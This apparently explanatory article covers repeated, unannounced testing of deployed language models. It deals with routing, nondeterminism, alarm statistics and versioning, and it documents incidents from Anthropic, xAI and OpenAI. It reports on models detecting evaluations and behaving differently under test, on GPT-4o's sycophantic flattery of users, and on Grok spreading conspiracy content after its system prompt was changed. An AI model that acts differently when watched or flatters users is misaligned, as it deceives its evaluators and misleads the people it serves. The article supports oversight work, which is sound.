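# Repeated and unannounced testing of deployed AI models

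## Why a test before release is not enough

A large language model writes by repeatedly computing, from the text so far, a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word), picking one and adding it to the text. Before release, developers test their models for skill at programming or mathematics, for accuracy, and for willingness to help with dangerous requests. Many publish the results in a system card, which regulators, business customers and researchers read as a description of the product. But the product then runs for months on machines that the company controls and can alter at any time. Repeated testing means sending the same inputs to the running product at intervals and comparing the answers. The testing is unannounced if the company does not know beforehand when it will happen or, ideally, that it happens at all.

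Tests before release are valuable, but developers mostly run them in controlled environments, which cannot reproduce the variety of real use, according to *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026). The paper, written for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, calls repeated testing after release a necessary complement. The system that people use may also have changed since the developer tested it.

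### One request and the layers it passes through

A program that uses a language model over the internet sends its requests to an endpoint, an address at which one provider offers one named model. The provider is the company that serves the model, whether or not it also built it. The name in the request may identify a snapshot, which is a single fixed version of the model, or it may be an alias, which the provider can point to a newer snapshot. The Chinese developer DeepSeek has kept the name deepseek-chat available since May 2024, and Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, count ten documented releases under that name over nineteen months. An application that used the name throughout that period received answers from a series of models without any change to its own code.

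The request may then pass through a router, software that selects which model will answer. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, a page for developers, automated classifiers check requests to GPT-5.3-Codex for signs of suspicious cyber activity and send high-risk traffic to GPT-5.2, which is less capable at cyber tasks. OpenAI also tells users of its programming interface that additional safety checks depend on the request and on recent activity in the account, so two people who type the same sentence may be treated differently.

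Next, the provider assembles the text that the model will process. It puts a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the user often cannot see, before the user's question. It may also add earlier conversation, documents from a database and descriptions of tools that the model can call, such as web search. The provider can change the tone or caution of every conversation at once by rewriting one sentence of the system prompt.

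At this stage the model uses its weights, the numbers that training produced and that determine the probabilities. A provider can train the weights further or quantise them, which means storing them at lower numerical precision to save memory and computing time. Hosts that serve the same public weights make different choices here. Abraham and Bucknall found that Together AI served the open model gpt-oss-120b at a compressed precision called MXFP4, while Groq did not disclose the precision it used.

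Serving software runs the model and selects its output tokens, and a safety classifier may also intervene. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that several recent Claude models come with classifiers that can decline a request. The calling program then receives a normal response with a refusal marker and can retry on another Claude model. In the chat application, a less capable model takes over, and Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* says users will see a notice and a label naming the model that answered. A tester who counts refusals may therefore be counting the classifier's refusals along with the model's. If the provider makes the classifier stricter, the count rises even though the model's weights are unchanged.

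The deployed system is all of these parts together, from routing to serving software, and they can change while the model's name stays the same. Anthropic commits in *Model IDs and versioning* to keeping the weights behind a model identifier fixed, but says there that the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic can change over time and occasionally produce minor differences in behaviour. The system also varies with where the model is accessed. Microsoft's Azure, for example, applies default content filters to OpenAI's models that OpenAI's own interface does not have.

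Abraham and Bucknall call a change a "silent update" if it affects a system's behaviour without being publicly linked to a named version and an effective date. Most of the nine developers they examined published substantial safety evaluations, but they found none that gave outsiders a way to check that the system now answering requests is the one that was evaluated.

### Three reasons for a gap

The system in use may differ from the one tested, most simply because something changed after the test. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) lists reasons a provider might make a change: to adopt faster software or hardware, defend against new jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to ignore its restrictions), save costs with a quantised version, or run a lighter model during peak traffic. Changes can also result from accident or sabotage, as with the altered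 system prompts that reached users of the chatbot Grok in 2025. Repeating the test addresses this problem, and the interval between tests limits how long a lasting change can go unnoticed. One repeat may be enough to catch a wholesale swap of models. Slow drift is harder to catch because each month's difference may be too small to stand out. Detecting it requires a longitudinal profile, which is a dated series of measurements of one system, with limits derived from that system's own history.

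A provider might also give tests special treatment. If it can route requests by content and by account, it has most of what it would need to serve a known tester better than the public, much as car makers built "defeat devices" that recognised an emissions test. OpenAI describes its routing as a safeguard, and the fact that the mechanism exists is not evidence of abuse. Special treatment can also arise from good intentions. OpenAI offers "trusted access" to verified security professionals so that they can keep using the more capable model for sensitive work. A researcher who tests through such an account may be measuring a system that an ordinary customer with the same request does not reach. Repeating the test does not help, since a provider that recognises the tester can return the same flattering result every month. Testers can guard against special treatment by testing unannounced, from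 an ordinary account, at an unpredictable time, and with inputs that the provider has not seen before.

In the third case, nobody changes anything and the provider treats testers like other users, but the model itself responds differently to a test. Rao and colleagues note that some models have been able to detect evaluations, an ability called evaluation awareness, which raises the suspicion that they behave differently in ordinary use. Keeping the test date secret from the provider doesn't prevent this, because the clues are in the text of the request. The test inputs have to resemble what real users send. A longitudinal profile built from recognisable test questions could look steady and be wrong throughout. It becomes useful if the tester keeps two series, one of conventional test questions and one of disguised ones, and tracks whether the gap between their results grows.

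### Why the same question gets different answers

A comparison over time would be easy if an unchanged system always gave the same answer. It usually does not, and part of the variation is intentional. For each candidate token *i* the model computes a score *z*ᵢ. The most common way of choosing among the candidates, temperature sampling, converts the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random. In the notation of Chauvin and colleagues,

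$$P(i,T)=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

where *T*, the temperature, is a setting that controls how strongly the draw favours the highest score. Imagine that a harmful request leaves the model with just two candidates for its first word, "Sorry" and "Sure", and that the score of "Sorry" is higher by 2. At a temperature of 1 the model begins with "Sorry" 88 per cent of the time. At 0.5 the figure is 98 per cent, and at 2 it is 73. At the middle setting, then, about one run in eight begins with "Sure", although nobody has touched the system.

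Software makes such draws with a pseudo-random number generator, and anyone who fixes its starting value, the seed, can repeat them if everything else stays the same. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on variability in AI agents, lists the other conditions as the weights, the complete input text, the decoding procedure and the numerical environment. It also notes that in a managed service, a seed usually cannot remove variation that comes from the serving side. When the model uses tools, outside sources such as web pages and databases may also change between runs, and a difference in one token can lead to a different search query and then a different result.

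Setting the temperature to 0 makes the model always pick the token with the highest score, which removes the random choice but does not guarantee identical answers. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces the remaining variation to how computers add. They store numbers with a limited count of digits, so the order of additions affects the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch, which depends on how busy the service is, can affect the order in which the server adds. If two candidate tokens have almost equal scores, a rounding difference caused by other users' traffic can decide between them, and everything after that token may differ.

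Thinking Machines, an AI company, sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to an open model, Qwen3-235B, 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 distinct answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and 8 with "New York City". With modified software that adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical, but the software was slower. In a separate speed trial on a smaller model, an improved version of it took 42 seconds for work that the standard version finished in 26. A tester cannot assume that a commercial provider has accepted such a slowdown.

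According to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, the number and version of the graphics processors can also change a response, and models that write out long chains of reasoning are especially sensitive because an early rounding difference can change the rest of the chain. Chauvin and colleagues observed the numerical variation directly by repeatedly sending the single letter "x" to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 over two weeks and recording log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gives to possible next tokens. The values fluctuated around an average across identical requests.

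A tester can check whether a provider has changed a model by comparing how often each kind of answer occurs. Comparing two single answers is not enough, because an unchanged model may refuse a request on Monday and comply on Tuesday, and a changed model may give the same answer on both days. Chauvin and colleagues therefore treat two systems as equivalent only if the distribution of responses is the same for every prompt.

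### Baseline, false alarm rate and power

A test battery is a fixed set of probes (inputs sent to test a system) with a rule for scoring the answers. Suppose a battery contains 100 harmful requests, and a deployed system refuses 95 of them one month and 92 the next. The first month's result is the baseline, the measurement against which the tester compares later ones. The tester then has to determine whether the drop means the system has become less careful.

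If the model has not changed and refuses each request with a probability of 95 per cent, independently of the others, two monthly counts will differ by three or more about four times in ten. A tester who raised the alarm at a difference of three would therefore often be reporting chance variation. A test's false alarm rate is the share of comparisons in which it reports a change when nothing has changed. Its power is the probability that it reports a change of a given size when that change has happened. The table gives approximate values for three possible alarm rules, calculated from the binomial distribution.

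| Report a change if the counts differ by at least | False alarm rate (true rate stays at 95%) | Power if the true rate falls to 92% | Power if the true rate falls to 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 41% | 61% | over 99% |
| 5 | 14% | 35% | 99% |
| 7 | 4% | 16% | 97% |

A threshold of seven keeps false alarms rare and would almost certainly catch a collapse to 80 per cent, but it would miss a real fall to 92 about five times in six. Lowering the threshold would catch more real falls but also cause more false alarms. More data reduces both errors. A tester needs roughly 1,060 requests in each month to detect the fall from 95 to 92 per cent with a power of 80 per cent and a false alarm rate of 5 per cent. The chance of at least one false alarm also grows with the number of comparisons. At a rate of 5 per cent per comparison, it reaches 46 per cent after twelve independent comparisons.

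The assumption that requests are independent and have equal odds is crude. If the battery is the same every month and most of its requests are ones the model always refuses, those requests add no variation, and the counts will vary less than the table implies. A tester can measure the actual variation by running the whole battery several times in quick succession and comparing the totals. Current practice seems to fall short of even this. In the workshops that Rao and colleagues describe, participants were still asking whether anyone had established performance baselines, and they wanted agreed thresholds for how much deviation would trigger a review.

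### The decisions a tester faces

The example also suggests an order of work. The tester first has to decide what kind and size of change would matter, since detecting a fall of three points takes far more requests than detecting a fall of fifteen. The next decisions are which endpoint and type of account to use, and how to record which version answered. The tester can then choose a detection method that is affordable at the intended frequency, and decide how many measurements to collect before using them to set alarm limits. After that, the tester decides when to test and whether to give the provider any notice. A burst of identical requests at the same hour each month is easy to recognise, so timing also affects whether the tests stay concealed. Finally, the tester decides whether to keep the old baseline or start a new series when the provider openly releases a new version.

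## Which changes to look for: cases from deployed systems

To decide what kind and size of change would matter, a tester can start with past failures. In 2025 and 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, each publicly explained how one of its deployed systems had started to behave worse. These accounts give dates, causes and sometimes sizes that outsiders could not have established. But they are a biased sample, because the companies wrote them about changes that people had noticed and disliked. Automated tracking can find changes that nobody complained about.

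### Faults in routing and serving

Anthropic runs its Claude models on three types of chips and sells access directly and through Amazon's and Google's cloud services. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), three separate faults in this infrastructure degraded answers in August and September 2025.

The first began on 5 August, when the router sent some requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers meant for a coming feature, inputs of up to a million tokens. At first it affected 0.8 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August engineers made a routine change to how they spread traffic across servers, and the share rose, reaching 16 per cent in the worst hour of 31 August. About 30 per cent of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in this period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Some were affected much more because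 the routing was "sticky", meaning that a wrong server that had answered once would probably answer the follow-up questions too. The misrouting peaked at 0.18 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's service and stayed below 0.0004 per cent on Google's. Anthropic corrected the routing on 4 September and finished rolling out the correction on 18 September, 44 days after the fault began.

The other two faults began in late August, in the software that picks tokens. A misconfiguration on one family of chips occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so an English question might get an answer with Thai characters in the middle. This lasted three days for two Opus models and eight for Sonnet 4. In the third fault, the most probable token sometimes vanished from the list of candidates. Some steps of the calculation used 16-bit numbers and others used 32-bit numbers,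 so they could rank different tokens highest. Engineers had patched this symptom in December 2024. When they rewrote the code and removed the patch, they exposed a deeper bug in a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens, which failed only for certain batch sizes and model configurations. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. Anthropic confirmed the bug in Haiku 3.5 but could never reproduce it on Sonnet 4.

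Users began reporting worse answers in early August, but Anthropic had trouble telling these reports from ordinary feedback and didn't open an investigation until late in the month. Its usual checks (benchmarks, safety evaluations, a trial on a small group of users) had missed the degradation, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and still completes the task. Privacy rules also kept engineers from reading most of the conversations that had gone wrong. Anthropic concedes that it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations and promised more sensitive ones that would run continuously on the systems serving the public.

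An outside monitor would have struggled too for most of that August. Suppose the model normally passes 95 per cent of a battery and every misrouted request fails, which is the easiest case for the monitor. At the initial share of 0.8 per cent, the pass rate drops to 94.2 per cent. Detecting that drop with a power of 80 per cent and a false alarm rate of 5 per cent takes roughly 14,000 requests in each period being compared. In the worst hour the pass rate drops to about 80 per cent, which a battery of 100 requests would almost certainly catch, provided it ran in that hour and the requests were independent. Sticky routing could undermine that independence, because a battery sent as one long conversation could land entirely on good servers or entirely on bad ones. It is safer to open a new session for each probe and spread the battery over several hours and accounts.

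### Changes in the application around the model

Claude Code users complained for about six weeks in the spring of 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes the complaints to three changes to the application, none of which affected the API.

On 4 March Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort, which controls how long the model thinks before it acts, from high to medium. At high effort Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long that the program appeared frozen, and internal tests had shown only slightly lower intelligence at medium. A notice in the program explained the change. Users soon complained that Claude Code felt less intelligent, although most of them kept the new default, and Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April.

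The second change was meant to reduce the cost of resuming an old session. Claude's reasoning normally stays in the conversation, where the model can later refer to its reasons for an edit. On 26 March engineers shipped code to clear the older reasoning once, when a session had been idle for more than an hour. A bug made the program clear it again at every later turn, so the model kept working with less and less of its earlier reasoning. Users noticed forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools. Human and automated code reviews and several kinds of software test missed the bug, and two unrelated experiments hid it from staff. Anthropic needed more than a week to find the cause and shipped a fix on 10 April.

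The third change, made on 16 April, was an instruction in the system prompt to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 words unless the task required more. Anthropic had tested it internally for several weeks and found no loss of quality. During the investigation, engineers used a broader set of evaluations and removed lines of the prompt to measure the effect of each (ablation). One evaluation showed a 3 per cent drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

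InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that people described very different symptoms because the three changes reached different users at different times. Anthropic began investigating reports in early March, but at first it could not reproduce the problems through its evaluations or its own use of the product. Some of its staff were using a build for testing new features, and the company has since promised to have more staff use the exact public version. It credits users who sent specific, reproducible examples with making the fixes possible.

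Tests sent through Anthropic's API would have shown no change during these weeks. Measuring what Claude Code users experience requires testing through Claude Code. Even then, single-question tests could not have revealed the caching fault, which appeared only when someone resumed a session after leaving it for an hour. Detecting the effect of the length instruction would take about 3,800 tasks in each run, at the same power and false alarm rate as before, if the 3 per cent means three percentage points on a test that the model passes 70 per cent of the time.

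### Rewritten system prompts

The Grok incidents of 2025 were shorter and far more conspicuous. *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) reported that in February the chatbot was blocking results that accused Elon Musk, who owns xAI, and Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI acknowledged a change to the system prompt and removed it. But *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (The Decoder, 2025) reported that, in tests in April, Grok had not gone back to naming the two men as major sources of disinformation, although xAI maintained that the prompt had not changed. The Decoder suspects other controls, such as further training of the model, but this is unproven. The episode is still a reason to keep testing after a provider announces that it has restored a prompt.

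In the early hours of 14 May, someone at xAI altered the prompt again. Grok, which answers posts on the social network X, began to bring up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa, a far-right conspiracy theory, whatever people asked. AFP's *Musk's xAI blames 'unauthorized' tweak for 'white genocide' posts* (2025) cites a user who asked how often HBO had changed its name. According to The Decoder, New York Times reporter Aric Toler was the first to document the pattern, and Heise's *Manipulation of the system prompt* reports that it lasted several hours. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that whoever made the change got around xAI's review process for prompt changes. The company promised to publish its system prompts and to set up a round-the-clock team for incidents that its automated systems miss.

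Less than two months later, Grok's instructions changed again. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that a code update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July caused the system to take in deprecated instructions. The update was live for 16 hours, during which Grok produced the posts known as "MechaHitler". The software developer Simon Willison (2025) reproduced the company's account of how it used ablation to find the lines responsible. One told the chatbot not to be afraid of offending politically correct people, and another told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering. Together they led Grok to reinforce any leanings already in a thread, including hate speech. This time the fault entered through code rather than an edit to the prompt, so a published prompt is evidence of what a provider intends to send but does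 not prove what the model receives.

Such changes are easy to miss because they are brief. A weekly test run at a random time has about a 10 per cent chance of catching a change that lasts 16 hours, and a daily test has a two in three chance. Detection also depends on the questions used. In May almost any question could expose the fault, including one about baseball. In July the behaviour depended on what other people had written in the thread, so a set of polite, isolated questions could have missed it.

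### Retrained weights

OpenAI's April 2025 update of GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, changed the model itself. The company had already released five major updates under the same name within a year. For each update, OpenAI has the model write responses, rates them with a set of reward signals and adjusts the model's weights to make highly rated responses more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's early assessment that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had kept flattery in check. The new version praised users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

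OpenAI began rolling out the ChatGPT update on Thursday, 24 April, and it reached everyone on Friday. By Sunday, early use and feedback had led OpenAI to rewrite the system prompt as a stopgap, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. A tester measuring daily would therefore have recorded three different systems under one name in less than a week. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread reports of flattery before the withdrawal. OpenAI had not announced the update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle.

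The checks before release had mostly looked good. In a trial with a small number of users, people seemed to like the new model, as one would expect if it flattered them. Some expert testers had said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the other results were good, which it calls the wrong decision. None of its release tests measured sycophancy, so there is no figure for how large the shift was. A monitor with a fixed battery of tests has the same weakness, since it scores only what its designers thought of. Saving every answer in full at least lets a tester score old answers later for a property that nobody had been looking for.

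### Lost ability or changed habits

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) measured such shifts well before these incidents. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, they compared the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models then behind ChatGPT. They sent both snapshots of each model the same questions at a temperature of 0.1. On 1,000 questions about whether a number was prime, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0 to 51.1 per cent, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6 to 76.2 per cent. The share of GPT-4's code that ran without edits fell from 52 to 10 per cent. The share of 100 sensitive questions that GPT-4 answered directly fell from 21 to 5 per cent, and from 78 to 31 per cent with a popular jailbreak added.

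GPT-3.5 gave a different answer to 27 per cent of opinion-survey questions in June than in March. Chance alone could not account for this shift, because when the researchers ran each snapshot twice, the answers differed between runs only 2.8 per cent of the time for March and 7.0 per cent for June.

Many readers took the paper as proof that GPT-4 had become less capable. The first version had reported an even steeper fall in accuracy on prime numbers, from 97.6 to 2.4 per cent, and Business Insider repeated those figures. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, objected that all 500 numbers in that test were prime, so a model that always answered "yes" would score 100 per cent. They added 500 composite numbers and found that the March version of GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite". They concluded that neither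 version could tell primes from composites and that only the usual guess had changed. They distinguished capability, which a model acquires in its long and expensive initial training, from behaviour, which cheaper and more frequent fine-tuning can alter.

The figure of 84.0 per cent comes from the revised paper, which uses 500 primes and 500 composites, but it does not quite settle the dispute. Chen, Zaharia and Zou drew their composites at random from the numbers between 1,000 and 20,000, and about 95 per cent of those composites have a factor below 30. Narayanan and Kapoor had deliberately excluded such easy cases. The March version may have tested for divisors properly, or it may have spotted the even numbers and multiples of five and guessed "prime" for the rest. The June version's results are easier to interpret. It called 99.7 per cent of the numbers composite, and its average answer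 had shrunk from 638 characters to four because it no longer reasoned step by step when told to.

The apparent decline in GPT-4's coding ability came from a change in formatting. The June version had put quotation marks around its programs, probably so that a chat window would display them neatly, and these marks stopped the code from running. With the extra text removed, the June version's success rate was 70 per cent, up from 52 per cent for the earlier version. Narayanan and Kapoor grant that a change in behaviour can hurt users as much as a loss of ability, because software built around the old format breaks. Testers should score format and correctness separately, and a set of yes-or-no questions should contain enough of both answers to reveal a change in how the model guesses.

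### What users' complaints are worth

Users noticed nearly all of the incidents above, often before the provider had confirmed them, and a monitor can collect their reports for free. But people also complain about products that have not changed. In July 2023, during the argument over whether GPT-4 had got worse, Willison (2023) thought it more likely that people were noticing more of its flaws because the novelty had worn off.

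A study of votes on Chatbot Arena bears him out, at least in part. On this public website a visitor writes a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for one of them, for a tie or for "both are bad". Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, took 1,260,967 votes from May 2023 to August 2024 in which both models were fixed versions, either dated snapshots or models with published weights. In its simplest form, their calculation is

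$$\text{BothBad}_{ipt}=\alpha_p+\beta\cdot\text{Months}_t+\varepsilon_{ipt}$$

The left side is 1 if vote *i* on pair *p* at time *t* was "both are bad" and 0 otherwise. The term *α*ₚ accounts for how good the two models in that pair are, and *ε* is the remaining variation, so *β* measures how verdicts on the same two models change from month to month. The estimate of *β* was 1.71 percentage points a month, against an average "both are bad" share of 17.1 per cent. The share rose in all 14 pairs that voters had judged often in both years, from 15.5 to 23.3 per cent overall.

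Controlling for language, content and difficulty barely changed the estimate, which suggests that harder prompts do not explain the rise. The same visitors became harsher by 1.90 points a month, and newcomers in 2024 were harsher on their first recorded vote than newcomers in 2023. People's choice between the two answers hardly changed during 2024, when the stronger model's share of the decisive votes showed no trend. Chen, Zheng and Zhu conclude that better models had raised the standard that people apply. Their data cannot show whether voters demanded more or only looked more closely, and the voters were a self-selected group with an interest in AI. Serving can also change while a model's weights stay fixed, as Anthropic's faults demonstrate, but a serving fault at one company would not explain a rise that was about as strong in pairs without any given model as in pairs with it.

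By contrast, Willison (2026), who had been sceptical three years earlier, wrote that the high volume of complaints in 2026 about Claude Code "was grounded in real problems". Rising standards are a poor explanation for a sudden wave of anger about one product. At the pace measured on Chatbot Arena, they would add a little over two points to the share of rejected answers in six weeks, though votes and complaints are different things. The Claude Code complaints also described particular failures that engineers could eventually reproduce, such as the model losing track of a session. Complaints that are concentrated in time, confined to one product and specific about what went wrong deserve much more weight than a general feeling that a model has become "dumber".

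Chen, Zheng and Zhu also tested a correction. When each of 18 frequently rated models was judged on its own votes, 17 appeared to get worse, and the average decline across all 18 was 1.40 points a month. After the researchers subtracted the monthly change they had estimated from other models' pairs, the average decline fell to 0.19 points. A monitor that uses human raters can make a similar correction by mixing answers from a frozen model into every round. Saved answers to fixed prompts would be a stricter reference, since only the raters could change.

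People report what annoys them, so complaints miss changes that users welcome, and no correction to the complaint data can fix this. Someone who gets help with a dangerous request that the system used to refuse has no reason to report it, and the first users to try the sycophantic GPT-4o were pleased with it. Testers therefore need separate probes for changes in safety behaviour, even when users seem content.

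### Kinds of change

Nearly every incident here began with a deployment on a known date, although the share of misrouted Sonnet 4 requests grew afterwards. The only gradual drift was in people's judgments. Slow drift in deployed systems may still be more common than these cases suggest, because it is less likely to cause the outcry that leads a company to investigate and publish.

| Change | Layer | Sudden or gradual | Lasting or brief | All users or some | Capability or safety behaviour |
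|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrouted Sonnet 4 requests, 2025 | Routing | Sudden, then growing | 44 days | Some: 0.8% of requests, 16% at the peak | Capability |
| Token-selection faults in Claude models, 2025 | Serving software | Sudden | Days to weeks | Some, varying with model and platform | Capability |
| Lower default effort in Claude Code, 2026 | Application setting | Sudden | 34 days | Everyone who kept the default | Capability |
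| Lost reasoning in Claude Code, 2026 | Application software | Sudden | 15 days | Some: sessions resumed after an hour | Capability |
| Length instruction in Claude Code, 2026 | System prompt | Sudden | 4 days | Users of three models in Claude Code | Capability: 3% on one evaluation |
| Grok on X, May and July 2025 | System prompt, and code that added instructions | Sudden | Several hours; 16 hours | Many users; in July it depended on the thread | Safety behaviour |
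| Sycophantic GPT-4o, 2025 | Weights | Sudden: two-day rollout | About 5 days | All ChatGPT users of the model | Safety behaviour |
| GPT-4, March to June 2023 | New snapshot | Unknown: only two versions compared | Lasting | Everyone who moved to the June snapshot | Both, along with habits and format |
| Harsher votes on Chatbot Arena, 2023–24 | None: the judges changed | Gradual | Lasting | Shared across models | Neither, though it looks like lost capability |

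## Getting access and tying each test to a version

The companies could date the incidents of 2025 and 2026 because their engineers had deployment records. An outside tester has only the model's answers and any notes made at the time. If the same set of tests gives a worse result in June than in May, the cause may be a new model under an old name, a stricter classifier, a faulty server or a setting in the tester's own script. To separate these causes, the tester has to know which system answered and under which settings. The tester also needs permission to run the tests, because the series ends if the provider closes the account.

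### What to write down at every run

| Record | What it can explain later |
|---|---|
| The model name requested, and the name and any fingerprint returned | Whether the provider re-pointed an alias or answered with another model |
| The provider and the interface: its own API, a cloud host or a chat application | Differences in filters, numerical precision and system prompt |
| The date and time of each request, in universal time | Whether a shift coincides with a release, an outage or a busy hour |
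| The region | A change that reached some servers before others |
| The type of account, its age and its recent use | Extra safety checks, or privileges such as trusted access |
| Temperature, seed, length limit, reasoning effort, tools and the tester's own system prompt | Changes that the tester caused |
| The full output, with refusal markers, error messages and log probabilities where available | Properties that nobody thought of scoring at the time |

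A fingerprint is a code that some providers return with an answer to identify the configuration that produced it. Like the model's name, the fingerprint is a claim by the provider.

A script should set every parameter explicitly, because a provider can change a default, as Anthropic did with the reasoning effort in Claude Code. The script should also record failed requests. If a provider starts to block the hardest probes and the script drops the errors, the score on the remaining probes may rise while the service gets worse.

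Providers also change their documentation. For their study of what providers disclose, Abraham and Bucknall sometimes had to reconstruct older pages from Internet Archive copies. A tester can avoid this by saving the changelog, the terms of service and the system card on the day of each run.

Testers can also run the battery on both a fixed snapshot and the alias that currently points to it. If the alias's results change while the snapshot's don't, the provider has probably re-pointed the alias. If both change on the same day, the cause is more likely something they share, such as a classifier, the serving software or the tester's script. The second run doubles the cost, and it is usually impossible in a chat application. Abraham and Bucknall examined seven providers that run both an API and a chatbot, and none disclosed which dated snapshot the chatbot was using. Chatbot testers therefore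 have to use the date and time in place of a version.

### From a model's name to its safety report

Abraham and Bucknall published these findings in August 2026 as the Silent Updates Scorecard. It covers nine developers that sell access to their own models (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21) and seven hosts, including Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services. The 29 main questions address topics such as version names, changelogs, the retirement of old models and whether safety results are linked to an identifiable model. Four more questions apply to hosts. Only public documents and ordinary API responses counted as evidence.

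A single rater did all the scoring and tied each score to a dated passage. A co-author then checked whether the evidence justified the scores but did not score the providers independently, so it is unknown how closely a second rater would have agreed. The totals, which average 16.4 points out of 37, therefore deserve some caution. OpenAI ranks first by points, and Cohere ranks first by percentage of the points that applied to it. The findings that no provider met a criterion are more reliable, because the researchers searched documentation and archives for counterexamples, and a single public one would refute such a finding.

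All nine developers expose versioned or dated identifiers. Five document a way to pin a version so that it doesn't change silently, and two publish a central list of the snapshots behind their aliases. Seven publish quantitative safety results, but only Anthropic names the exact snapshot it evaluated, and it does so only in part. None of the nine gives outsiders a way to trace an API response to the evaluation of the system that produced it.

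Abraham and Bucknall call the missing connection a chain of custody, after the record of who has handled a piece of evidence. A complete chain would connect the identifier that the API returns, the snapshot that the developer evaluated and the content policy that applied to that snapshot. The chain is incomplete for GPT-5. Developers request dated snapshots such as gpt-5-2025-08-07, but OpenAI's system card gives detailed safety scores for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main" without identifying the dated snapshot that produced them. A tester who gets a worse result from the August snapshot cannot tell whether the model has become worse or is not the one that OpenAI scored.

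Anthropic states in the system card for Claude Opus 4.7 that it ran its evaluations on the final released snapshot. But some of the dangerous-capability results are the highest scores across several internal snapshots, including versions without safeguards. Using the highest score is sensible for judging the worst case, but it makes a poor baseline because the public system would probably score lower even if nothing had changed since release.

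Even if the provider named an exact snapshot, an outside tester would still have to rely on the provider's word. The tester should therefore run the full battery on the day of release and use the result as the baseline. Later runs can then show whether the public system has changed since release, whether or not it matches the system described in the system card.

A good naming scheme can help testers tie results to a version, as DeepSeek and the host Replicate show. DeepSeek moved the alias "deepseek-chat" from release to release, so a tester who recorded only that name would not know which release produced each result. The tester could work this out later from DeepSeek's release notes, but only if the results were dated and only for changes that DeepSeek announced. Replicate identifies each deployment by a content hash, a code computed from the deployed files, so changing the files changes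 the code. Old versions remain available under their hashes, so testers can return months later and request the exact version they tested before.

Abraham and Bucknall found nothing equivalent at any other host or developer, and they take Replicate as proof that a commercial service can offer fixed, checkable versions. That seems right for the weights and the code packaged with them, but customers still have to trust that Replicate is running the files that match the hash. The hash also can't cover filters or routers outside the packaged files, and those layers caused several of the 2025 and 2026 incidents in the large closed services.

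Hosts also retire the same model at different times. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on 20 April 2026, while Amazon's Bedrock listed it until 10 September, 143 days later. If testers switch hosts to keep testing an old model, they should start a new series, since filters and numerical precision may differ.

### Customers, registered evaluators and evaluators on site

| Kind of access | What the tester sees | Room for surprise |
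|---|---|---|
| Ordinary customer | The product as the public receives it, without its internal workings | Most: the provider does not know of the test unless it recognises the account or the probes |
| Registered evaluator | Whatever the provider opens, which may include unreleased models and raw reasoning | Little: the provider knows who is testing and when, though not always with which probes |
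| Evaluator inside the company | Internal systems, records and staff, within the limits of an agreement | Some: the company knows the evaluators are present but may not know what they will examine on a given day |

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes black-box, grey-box and white-box access. Customers have black-box access, which means they can send inputs and read outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal quantities, such as log probabilities, which a few providers also offer to customers. White-box access is full access to the model, including the ability to train it further.

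Charnock and colleagues see two drawbacks in testing only the commercial product. Its safeguards can hide what the model is able to do, and request limits can prevent statistically significant results. The safeguards are hardly a drawback for someone who wants to measure the deployed system, because they are part of it. Request limits can be a serious problem for detecting small faults, such as the early stage of Anthropic's misrouting, which take thousands of requests to detect. If a rate limit spreads those requests over weeks, averaging the results hides a brief fault.

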